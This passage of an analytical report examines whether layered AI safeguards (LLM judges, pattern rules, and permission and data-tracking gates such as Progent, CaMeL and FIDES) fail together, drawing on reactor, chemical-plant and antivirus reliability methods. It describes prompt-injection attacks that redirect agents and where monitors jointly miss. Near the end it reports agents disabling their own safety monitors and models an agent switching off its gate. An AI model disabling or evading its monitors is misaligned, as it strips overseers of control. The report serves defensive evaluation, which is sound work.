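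When "review" is counted as a miss instead, a pair of judges was equivalent to 1.22 to 1.44 layers, and the rules plus one judge were equivalent to 1.86 to 2.09. All four judges together were equivalent to only 1.65. All four missed the same 19 actions, and the rules caught all but 2 of these.

The pattern also held when the judges changed substantially. The provider had answered many of the requests for Opus 5 with the older Opus 4.8, so Yang collected the Claude verdicts again with fixed, older versions. Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 dangerous actions, compared with 95 for Sonnet 5. Pairs of judges still counted as 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules paired with a judge counted as 1.88 to 2.18.

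The rules and the judges also raised different false alarms, which is a drawback of using both because false alarms add up unless they overlap. The rules flagged 17 of 246 harmless actions, and each of the four judges flagged at most one of those 17.

### Different vendors, same kind of layer

Using a second judge from another company made little difference. GPT-5.5 at first looked somewhat more independent of the Claude judges than they were of one another. Its pairs with them came to 1.40 to 1.57 layers, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for pairs of Claude judges. About half of this gap disappeared when Yang counted "review" as a miss. Yang also had no record of the exact version or settings behind GPT-5.5's verdicts, so he added a DeepSeek judge, with complete records, on two of the study's three sets of actions. With "review" counted as a miss, DeepSeek's pairs with the other four judges came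 to 1.26 to 1.34 layers, similar to pairs of Claude judges. Its pair with the fixed rules came to 1.83.

This fits the broader finding that different companies' models make similar mistakes. But all the judges used much the same prompt, which may explain some of the overlap. Judges given different instructions or different information about the agent's task might overlap less.

Antivirus software offers an older test of whether a second vendor helps. The engines in these studies all worked the same way, by comparing files with signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. In *Diversity for Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) submitted 1,599 malicious programs, which decoy computers had collected in 2008, to 32 engines every day for up to 30 days. They excluded the six worst engines from the comparison. None of the other 26 caught every program every day, but 80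 of the 325 possible pairs did, as did just over half of the groups of three.

A second engine helped, but the engines' failures were not independent. *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2012), a fuller report on the same data, shows that the average pair missed roughly a tenth as much as the average single engine. All 26 engines missed less than 10% and 16 of them missed less than 1%, so if their failures had been independent, the average pair would have missed less than a twentieth as much. The report also shows that some programs were harder to catch than others, the kind of variation Eckhardt and Lee described. With only the ten best engines included, most programs were much easier to catch, but the hardest still got past those engines at least half the time.

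The benefit shrank when a related team repeated the test with newer malware. In *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?*, Cukier, Gashi and colleagues (2013) used 922 programs collected in August 2012 and the best 35 of 42 engines. Fewer than 12% of pairs of engines caught everything, down from almost 25% in the earlier test. Some malware got past 31 engines, while none in the earlier data had got past more than 14 on any one day. The overlap in what engines missed one year was a poor guide to the overlap four years later.

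Combining different antivirus engines may have helped more than combining different judges does because signatures record particular programs. One vendor may list a program days before another, so a system with several engines is exposed only until the first vendor lists it. Language models generalize from large and probably overlapping bodies of text, so a case that is new to one is more likely to be new to all. This explanation is untested, and the studies aren't strictly comparable. In particular, the antivirus data contains no harmless files, so it can't show how many false alarms the extra engines would have caused.

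### Better rules that added nothing

Yang also added a pack of patterns for cloud services to the rules. Counting "review" as a miss, this cut the rules' miss rate by 20%, from 13.9% to 11.1%. To see how much this would help a stack, Yang counted how many of the joint misses in each of the four possible groups of three judges a further layer would catch.

| Layer added to three judges | Its own miss rate | Extra catches, summed over the four groups |
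|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rules with the cloud pack | 11.1% | 86 |
| The fourth judge | 13.3% | 22 |
| A list of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The pack added nothing because it mostly caught actions that the judges already caught. Nearly all its effect was on the cloud-related actions, where all four judges had already caught every dangerous action that the pack newly caught. Even the crude list of 50 patterns, which missed six in seven dangerous actions, contributed something. This is the same problem as with Filters A and B, where the filter with the better score protected less.

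The pack even made the stack look worse when measured in equivalent layers. On the cloud-related set, the rules and Opus together fell from 2.05 layers to 1.88, although the same number of dangerous actions got past both. The rules missed fewer actions than before, but the joint misses stayed the same, so Opus also missed a larger share of the actions the rules still missed. A developer who relied on equivalent layers could therefore reject an upgrade that did no harm, a problem the joint miss rate doesn't have.

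One rule pack isn't enough evidence that improving rules is always pointless. Patterns written for the actions that judges miss would be more likely to help, but a developer first has to find out which actions those are.

### Actions the rules were not written for

The rules' 13.4% miss rate is an average over three test sets. AgentTrust's developers had tuned the patterns on the first set. They wrote the second after freezing the rules, but then added patterns where it exposed gaps. The rules missed about 6% of the dangerous actions in each of these two sets. The third set covers subjects the patterns did not target, such as cloud identities, databases and software supply chains, and the rules missed 46 of its 87 dangerous actions (52.9%).

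Yang's earlier report, *AgentTrust* (2026), attributes this to patterns recognizing threats with a fixed signature but not those that depend on intent. On the unfamiliar actions, including the harmless ones, the rules gave the right verdict 48.1% of the time, compared with about 84% to 85% for the judges.

Yang's counts and correlations imply that the rules added little on this set. If "review" counts as a catch, GPT-5.5 and Opus each missed one of the 87 dangerous actions, Sonnet missed three and Haiku missed four. The rules caught two of Haiku's misses and none of the others. A company whose agents mostly do this kind of work would have gained almost nothing from these rules, whatever their correlation with the judges across all three sets.

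Combining the sets also makes the rules and the judges look more independent than they were within each set, because the rules did worst where the judges did well, which lowers the overall correlation. Yang adjusted for this using odds ratios. Each ratio is the odds that a judge misses an action the rules also miss, divided by the odds that it misses one the rules catch, so 1 means independence. The adjusted ratios for the four pairs of rules and a judge ranged from 1.7 to 4.0, so all four pairs leaned toward failing together, but there were too few joint misses for any ratio to be statistically significant.

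A non-significant correlation doesn't establish independence. Yang had specified a separate test for that, which required the plausible range for the unadjusted odds ratio to fall between 0.5 and 2. No pair passed. The range was 0.37 to 1.79 for the rules and Opus, and 0.31 to 10 for the rules and GPT-5.5. For three of the four pairs, the data could not have met the standard even if the odds ratio had been exactly 1. All four passed a looser test, which required φ to be below 0.3, but so did GPT-5.5 and Sonnet, whose odds ratio was 8.5. Yang had included pairs of judges to check the looser test, and rejected it because this pair passed.

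The contrast was also weaker on another team's data. Yang ran the rules and three Claude judges on 558 risky shell scripts from a public benchmark, RedCode-Exec. On a scale where 0 is complete dependence and 1 is independence, the rules with a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own actions. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19. Pairing a judge with the rules was therefore still better than pairing it with another judge, but only about midway to independence. Every layer missed most of the scripts. Yang counted a warning as a miss, so some of these verdicts may have been reasonable for scripts that were only mildly dangerous.

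It is also unclear why the judges miss so many of the same actions. They may share a flaw, or some actions may be hard for any judge. To separate the two explanations, Yang scored each action's difficulty for a given pair of judges by how many of the other layers had missed it. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on which layers supplied the score and how Yang counted "review". The rules' misses are a weak indicator of what is hard for a judge, so including them made the score less accurate and lowered the estimate. The unexplained part may therefore reflect a poor measure of difficulty as easily as a shared flaw. There was no evidence for one suspected flaw, that disguised commands fool several judges at once. Pairs of judges jointly missed disguised commands less often than plain ones, but there were very few such misses to compare.

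### When a gate asks a person

GPT-5.5 chose "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, while the other judges chose it for 2 to 17 and the rules for 3. Five of Yang's conclusions change depending on whether "review" counts as a catch or a miss, and in all five, counting it as a catch makes GPT-5.5 look better.

| Result | "Review" is a catch | "Review" is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's miss rate | 1.4% | 9.8% |
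| φ between GPT-5.5 and each Claude judge | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Comparisons where rules and a judge significantly beat two judges | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Joint misses of the three Claude judges that GPT-5.5 catches | 21 | 13 |
| Equivalent layers, GPT-5.5 with a Claude judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |

Yang describes all five as reversals, which is a little strong for the last, where an apparent advantage only halved. The first is more serious for a buyer, because GPT-5.5 is easily the best judge by one count and about as good as Haiku or Opus by the other.

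The right count depends on what happens after the referral. If an agent works overnight and the system lets an action proceed when nobody answers, "review" counts as a miss. If the action waits for a decision, the outcome depends on the reviewer. A reviewer who wrongly approved one in five of GPT-5.5's 47 referrals would let through about nine dangerous actions, raising its miss rate from 1.4% to about 3.1%. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so we can't tell from the study which column is closer to practice.

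### Gates that limit permissions or track data

Yang tested only one kind of fixed rule, text patterns. Other fixed rules restrict which tools an agent may use and how, or track where its data came from, without looking for signs of harm. Researchers designed these mainly to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email.

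*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a gate that checks the tool name and details of each request. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's own Slack account. The rules for this task might allow the agent to read 20 emails and to send Slack messages only to that account. Progent blocks anything the rules don't allow. If one of the emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, the attempt fails because no rule allows sending email, so Progent doesn't have to recognize the instruction as malicious.

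In Progent, a language model writes the rules for each task before the agent reads any outside content, and can propose changes as the agent learns more. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether each change would permit anything new. Changes that only remove permissions take effect at once, and the rest need approval. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with planted attacks, Progent cut the attackers' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though the test setup approved every request for more permissions.

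Progent always enforces its rules the same way, but the rules depend on a model's judgment. In the main tests, GPT-4o both ran the agent and wrote its permissions. If it misunderstands what a task requires, the agent may attempt the wrong action and the gate may permit it. Hand-written patterns don't share this cause of failure with the agent. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that Progent can't stop harm within the permissions a task needs. For example, if a web page tricks a shopping agent into choosing the attacker's product, the purchase is still an allowed action.

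CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, also tracks data. As Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLoT*, one model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model, which can't use any tools, reads untrusted content and extracts values such as an email address. The software that runs the plan records where each value came from and who may read it, and checks these records against a policy before each tool call. A malicious email can therefore change a value, but it can't add a step to the plan. If the email substitutes the attacker's address, a policy can still block sending a document there because the address came from an untrusted source. A sandbox offers less protection here. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox permits email at all, confidential data can leave in a plausible message.

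CaMeL checks each tool call separately, so its policies can't easily express a requirement about the whole task, such as closing or escalating every incident ticket before finishing. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the complete plan before it runs. Their method assumes a loop may repeat any number of times, so it may reject some safe plans.

Microsoft's FIDES (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025, *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*) attaches two labels to every piece of data, one for whether its source is trusted and one for who may read it. Anything that draws on an untrusted source is labeled untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result. One policy allows important actions only if untrusted data had no part in them, and another allows information to go only to people who may read it.

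The first policy is very restrictive for an ordinary agent, because a single untrusted email makes all the agent's later decisions untrusted. FIDES instead stores such content in variables that the agent can pass on without reading. If the agent needs information about the content, a separate model without tools can answer a narrow question, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. An attacker who controls the email can change that answer from yes to no, but can't give the agent new instructions.

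On AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, and none succeeded with the policies in force. This result depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, which a company can't do for attacks it hasn't seen. The policies also reduced the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
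|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no policies | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary, with policies | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

A stronger model reduces the cost. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

Data tracking doesn't check whether a decision is sensible. In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if any transaction looked suspicious. The agent judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description. FIDES allowed this because the decision used only trusted data. For the same reason, it would allow the coding agent from the earlier example to delete a database's only backup. A permission rule could protect the backup folder, but only if someone had thought to write one. FIDES also doesn't prevent a malicious email from spoiling a summary,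 or an observer from inferring secrets from the order of the agent's actions.

A judge can look for such mistakes, so the two kinds of gate seem to complement each other. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) recommends letting a fixed check overrule a judge's approval, but never the reverse, so that nobody can undo the check by persuading the judge. It also lists weaknesses of judges that no fixed check can repair, such as misranking the severity of problems.

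It is unknown how often such a gate and a judge would fail on the same action, and Yang found no measurement of this in the work on CaMeL, FIDES or Progent. Persuasive wording can't change the outcome of a permission check, so there is reason to expect a gate and a judge to fail together less often than two judges would. But the harmful actions that pass a permission check are the ones the task's permissions allow. Many of them will look like ordinary work, which may make them hard for a judge to catch as well.

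## Designing layers to fail apart and testing whether they do

A developer may have good reason to expect a permission check and an LLM judge to fail on different actions, but have no measurements to prove it. Nuclear regulators and chemical engineers often make decisions without such measurements, because the accidents they want to prevent are too rare to count. They judge independence mainly by examining how the layers were built and what they share.

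### Six kinds of difference

*Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994), written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a way to find shared weaknesses without estimating probabilities. An analyst divides a reactor's protection system into blocks, such as separate computers, and assumes that all identical blocks fail at once in the most damaging credible way. If the rest of the plant can't keep the consequences within limits, the design may need something different enough to survive the same failure. Preckshot doesn't allow the analyst to multiply the failure probabilities of blocks that are too similar.

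Preckshot compares blocks on six kinds of diversity. For each kind, the table lists the corresponding choice about a filter and summarizes the evidence from AI systems.

| Kind of diversity | Example in a reactor | Choice about a filter | Evidence from AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and software | Analog and digital circuits, or different algorithms | How it decides | Measured, mostly favorable |
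| Signal | Measuring both pressure and neutron flux | What information it reads | Measured, with mixed results |
| Human | Different companies or teams | Who wrote its policy | None, only analogy |
| Human | Different people calibrating each instrument | Where its labels come from | Indirect |
| Equipment | Different processors | Which model it descends from | Measured, with little benefit found |
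| Functional | Inserting control rods or injecting boron | What it does about the harm | None, only analogy |

Of the ways to make filters differ, varying how they decide has the best support. Preckshot ranks two fundamentally different designs from one manufacturer above the same design from two manufacturers. Yang's results on agents' actions fit this ranking, because fixed rules and a judge overlapped much less than judges from different companies did. Superficial differences rank low. For example, some reactor relays shut the plant down when they receive power and others when they lose it, but this difference protected against shared failures less than engineers had supposed. By analogy, asking one copy of a judge whether an action is dangerous and another copy whether it is safe probably adds little protection.

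Changing what a filter reads is less certain to help. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier made different errors despite similar training data, but in Karne's study both probes and guard models had trouble with indirect requests, possibly because they all examined the same request. In Preckshot's strongest form of signal diversity, the instruments measure different quantities by different physical effects. For the coding agent about to delete a folder, the equivalent might be a gate that checks the storage system for another copy of the database. The result wouldn't depend on how the agent describes the command.

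The case for having different people write each layer's policy comes from software projects, such as the one at KFK, where gaps in a shared specification misled several teams. As for using separate labels, retraining experiments have shown that a guard's training data changes what it misses, but they didn't compare layers that share labels with layers that don't.

A filter bought from another company may still fail together with the other layers. Preckshot warns that two suppliers may buy the same circuit boards and sell them under their own labels, and two companies' filters may likewise be fine-tuned from the same open-weight model. Even using a different model may not help much, as Yang found with the DeepSeek judge.

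A layer with a different function might not need to recognize harm. If the storage system keeps every deleted folder for a month, the company can recover its database even when the agent and the gate both misjudge the command. This works only for harm that can be undone, so it doesn't help with leaked customer records.

None of these differences makes up for poor quality. Preckshot notes that an organization new to reactor protection may guarantee both diversity and fundamental errors. An analyst also cannot simply count the differences, because they overlap. For example, a different processor forces programmers to use different compilers. Researchers later developed a method that scores diversity numerically, but the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024) warns that nobody has benchmarked it and that applicants should not rely on it alone.

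### The beta factor

Engineers who need a number for shared failures often use the beta factor, β. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, define it as the fraction of a component's failures that result in a common cause failure. The model treats the rest as independent. For two layers that each miss a share p of cases, this gives

joint miss rate ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

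If each layer misses 1% of cases and β is 10%, the two terms are 0.1% and about 0.008%. About 0.108% of cases therefore get past both layers, nearly 11 times as many as if the layers failed independently, and almost all of these misses have a common cause. When misses are rare and equally frequent in the two layers, β nearly equals φ.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, lets engineers estimate β from a checklist. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, 2024) describes the checklist, which has 37 questions on eight kinds of defense, such as physical separation and staff training. The total score gives a β between 0.5% and 5% for units that process signals, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for devices that act, such as valves. Govardhan Rao and colleagues point out that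 the standard doesn't explain how its writers chose the points for each answer.

Field experience suggests higher values. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas facilities in Norway and proposed values of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in an existing handbook. For fire dampers, common causes affected 23 of the 44 dangerous failures that automatic checks had not detected. Some facilities had no common cause failures in certain equipment while others had many, so even a well-founded average may not fit a particular site.

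AI filters can have a β well above the standard's range. In Yang's study, Haiku and Opus each missed 59 of 560 dangerous actions, including 29 that both missed. The formula above gives a β of about 46%, more than four times the highest value the checklist can produce. The checklist also suits AI filters poorly, because IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) describes the method as one for hardware failures, and a judge's errors are more like design faults.

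The checklist's questions carry over to AI systems better than its numbers do. Govardhan Rao and colleagues' longer version includes two questions that a developer could answer about a filter: whether different groups worked from separate requirements, and whether a second manufacturer's equipment is merely re-badged.

Hauge and colleagues also show how a fault in one shared component can look like several separate failures. At one facility, some emergency valves closed too slowly during a fire. The valves all depended on one hydraulic unit, which workers had recently overhauled, probably leaving air in the lines. Filters can likewise share the software that acts on their verdicts. A bug in that software undermined the early test of Constitutional Classifiers, and connecting a second classifier to the same software probably wouldn't have helped.

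### Layers that the accident can disable

Chemical engineers apply a stricter rule. They count a layer as independent only if neither the event that starts the accident nor the action of another layer can impair it, according to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary entry *Independent Protection Layer (IPL)*. In a layer of protection analysis, engineers estimate how often the starting event occurs and multiply by each independent layer's chance of failing. They leave out any layer that breaks the rule. *Dependent, independent, and pseudo-independent protection layers in risk analysis* notes that ignoring a partly dependent layer is too pessimistic, while assuming independence can be too optimistic.

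Deciding which layers qualify is harder than it sounds. After the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot in England, Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) examined companies' analyses on behalf of Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*. Some analyses treated dependence between starting events and layers inconsistently. Others split a starting event into several errors and assumed these were independent, which could make an accident look unrealistically rare. HSE (2016) later warned that the method suits complex systems poorly, partly because the same operator may both run the process and have to intervene when it goes wrong. An agent that decides when to call a safety check has much the same dual role.

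The rule is useful for finding ways in which one failure could remove both layers, but it is all-or-nothing and therefore too crude to measure how much a filter protects. Applied strictly, it would count an activation probe as no protection, because a model's failure to register harm also impairs the probe, yet Anthropic's probe stopped many attacks.

An agent may be able to change its own monitoring. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had disabled or weakened systems meant to catch their misbehavior, according to The Korea Times article *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

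Suppose a gate misses 1% of dangerous commands while it is running, but an agent has already switched it off for 5% of the dangerous commands it attempts. About 6% of dangerous commands then get through, six times the miss rate measured in testing. A test on labeled commands can't reveal this, because the testers make sure the gate checks every command.

Preckshot is skeptical of claims that two programs on one computer are independent when only the operating system keeps them apart. For an agent, it is safer to put the gate on a system that the agent has no permission to change, and to block every command unless the gate approves it. The NRC mentions a similar device, a watchdog timer that works independently of the main software and puts equipment into a safe state. Preckshot cautions that such timers have been hard to implement reliably, so a developer should also switch the gate off on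 purpose and check that the agent's commands stop.

Shared tools are a less visible link between layers. The NRC's criteria for diverse systems rule out common engineering or maintenance tools whose failure could affect both systems. If one coding agent maintains both a filter and the training code for the model it protects, an error by the agent could weaken both layers at once.

### Relaxing one layer because another exists

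People can also make layers depend on each other by trusting a second layer too much. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that extra guards at nuclear sites can backfire, because guards may do less when they know others are on duty, and organizations that feel safer may take more risks.

Suppose a model answers 10% of harmful requests, and a new filter misses 10% of those, which reduces the joint miss rate to 1%. The company trusts the filter, so it relaxes the model's refusal training to satisfy users who complain about false alarms, and the model now answers 30% of harmful requests. If the filter still misses 10% of these, the joint miss rate rises to 3%, which erases two of the nine percentage points the company gained. The filter's miss rate and φ can both stay the same, so a developer who tracks only those figures would overlook the loss.

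Relaxing a layer can be reasonable, for example if some customers legitimately need help that the model would otherwise refuse. But the developer should then stop counting the model's refusals as protection on that work. A developer can detect unintended relaxation by testing each layer with the others switched off and comparing the results between releases.

### What a clean test result can show

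Suppose a test of n harmful cases finds no joint misses. If the true joint miss rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound, the highest rate that the result leaves reasonably plausible:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. With 560 cases, the number of dangerous actions in Yang's study, finding no joint misses would support a joint miss rate of no more than about 0.5%. Supporting a rate of one in a million would take about three million cases with no joint misses. The rules and Opus jointly missed 7 of Yang's 560 actions, or 1.25%, which raises the upper bound to about 2.3%.

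The bound holds only if the cases are independent draws from the harmful cases the system will face. Ten rewordings of each of 56 requests make 560 prompts, but if all ten versions of a request always have the same result, the bound is 3/56, or more than 5%. The bound also doesn't cover an attacker who keeps searching or a model that the developer has since retrained. The NRC accepts testing alone as proof against shared design faults only if the tests cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, which is impossible for a system that accepts ordinary language.

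Finding no joint misses in a test is even weaker evidence of independence. If two layers are independent and each misses 1% of cases, both will miss the same case 0.01% of the time. After a test of 560 cases with no joint misses, the true joint miss rate could still be 53 times as high, with a φ of about 0.5. The test is weak because only five or six cases are likely to get past layer 1, and only those show how well layer 2 catches what layer 1 misses.

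The developer could try to show that the joint miss rate is at most twice what independence predicts. That would take 15,000 cases without a joint miss, but two independent layers would produce at least one joint miss in that many cases about 78% of the time. A realistic test therefore needs more cases, so that it can support the claim even with a few joint misses.

Testing the filter only on harmful requests that the model answers saves some work. If the model answers one harmful request in a thousand, a filter that catches 3,000 of those answered requests without a miss supports a joint failure rate of about one in a million. But finding 3,000 answered requests means sending the model about three million harmful ones. A developer could instead write requests that the model is likely to answer, though these might not resemble the ones that users will send.

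### Why independence can't be verified at very low failure rates

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli (1991) explained why measuring each layer separately and multiplying the failure rates can't replace such large tests for software in aircraft and other life-critical systems. Such a system might need a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour flight. At that rate, a single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take about 114 years.

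How much redundancy improves reliability depends on whether the redundant parts fail independently. Butler and Finelli consider three versions of a program that decide by majority vote once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any decision. If the versions fail independently, the chance that the system fails within an hour is about one in a hundred million. Without that assumption, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred.

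Narrowing that range requires knowing how often two versions fail together. But joint failures count toward the system's own failure rate, so if the system has to be extremely reliable, they must be extremely rare too. Measuring how often they happen takes about as long as testing the whole system, so it saves almost no time.

Butler and Finelli also show how a long test can mislead. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and coincident failures occur once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would have about a 92% chance of finding no coincident failures. If the testers concluded that the versions were independent, they would estimate the system's failure rate at three in ten billion per hour. The true rate would be about one in ten million, more than 300 times higher.

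A better theory of dependence doesn't solve the problem, because someone would have to check its predictions at the same very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments can disprove an assumption such as independence, but can never prove it for software this reliable.

Many AI defenses are still far from this range. Yang and Karne each found many joint misses in tests with fewer than 700 harmful cases. Developers can measure such rates directly, so they don't need to assume independence. The argument applies when a company claims a very low rate, and it will matter more as filters improve.

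Computers can also process test prompts much faster than an aircraft can accumulate flying hours. It is harder to find millions of realistic cases and judge the results. An automatic grader that is wrong once in a thousand would make about 3,000 errors in three million cases, far more than the handful of joint misses at issue.

### Comparing failure modes by reasoning

Where measurement is impractical, researchers can reason about what would defeat each layer. Dung and Mai did this for seven techniques for building or training a safe model. They asked whether each technique might fail under these seven conditions:

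- The technique costs too much, in money or performance, for companies to adopt it.
- AI capabilities become extreme or advance in sudden jumps.
- Models learn early in development to pretend to be aligned.
- AI systems collude with one another.
- Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly.
- Checking a task is not much easier than doing it.
- Good behavior in training turns into dangerous behavior in new situations.

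The next table summarizes their judgments. It omits conditions that they marked as unclear.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions it withstands |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People's judgments guide training | Cost, collusion |
| AI feedback | An AI's judgments guide training | Cost |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | Cost |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | Pretended alignment |
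| Representation engineering | Researchers change how a model represents concepts internally | All except pretended alignment and dangerous generalization |
| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | Pretended alignment, narrow bad training, difficult checking, dangerous generalization |
| Iterated amplification | A person divides hard tasks among AIs, and a stronger AI learns from the combined result | All except cost and dangerous generalization |

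The three techniques that fit most easily into current training share nearly all their failure modes, so a company that uses both human and AI feedback shouldn't count them as two independent layers. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, because dangerous generalization is the only condition in which both fail. Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining them. They also argue that research should often favor a technique with unusual failure modes over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest.

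That advice has limits, because a very unreliable layer can add less than a duplicate of a good one. The analysis also can't provide a value for φ. Dung and Mai count a condition as a failure mode if it brings a non-negligible chance of failure, so a technique that rarely fails under that condition gets the same mark as one that nearly always fails. Two techniques with the same mark might also fail on different occasions.

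Some of the judgments are also uncertain. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and their table and text disagree on at least three of the 49 entries. For example, they list iterated amplification in the table as withstanding pretended alignment and collusion, but write in the text that it may be prone to both. Their comparison leaves out external filters, but a developer could draw up a similar table for a model and its filters and use it to choose which joint failures to test for.

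### What a developer would have to report

Chemical engineers count a safeguard as a protection layer only if people can audit it, as AIChE's *Spotlight on Safety* explains. The NRC's reviewers likewise look for a record of the weaknesses systems share, the evidence for each measure meant to address them, and the consequences of any weaknesses that remain. A developer who claims that a model's refusals and filters fail independently could provide a comparable record.

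The most important results to publish would be four counts from one set of harmful cases: the cases that both layers missed, only the model missed, only the filter missed, and neither missed. The developer has to measure the model's misses with the filters off. Readers can then calculate both miss rates, the joint miss rate and φ. Separate counts for each type of case would show how much of the overlap comes from differences in difficulty between types.

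To check the claim, readers would also need:

- the source of the cases, the number that are truly distinct, and the upper bound on the joint miss rate
- the largest departure from independence that the developer would accept, chosen before the test
- each filter's threshold, the false alarms from the whole stack, and what happens to cases that a filter refers to a person
- the results of attacking the assembled stack, which separate tests can predict badly, and of the same attack on the unprotected model
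- any policies, labels, training data, parent models or maintenance tools that the layers share, and whether the filter's verdicts helped to train the model
- what an agent can change in its own monitoring, and what happened when testers switched a filter off
- the exact versions tested, and each layer's separate miss rate in later releases

Some of these details, such as thresholds, could help attackers. A developer could show those to outside evaluators and still publish the counts.
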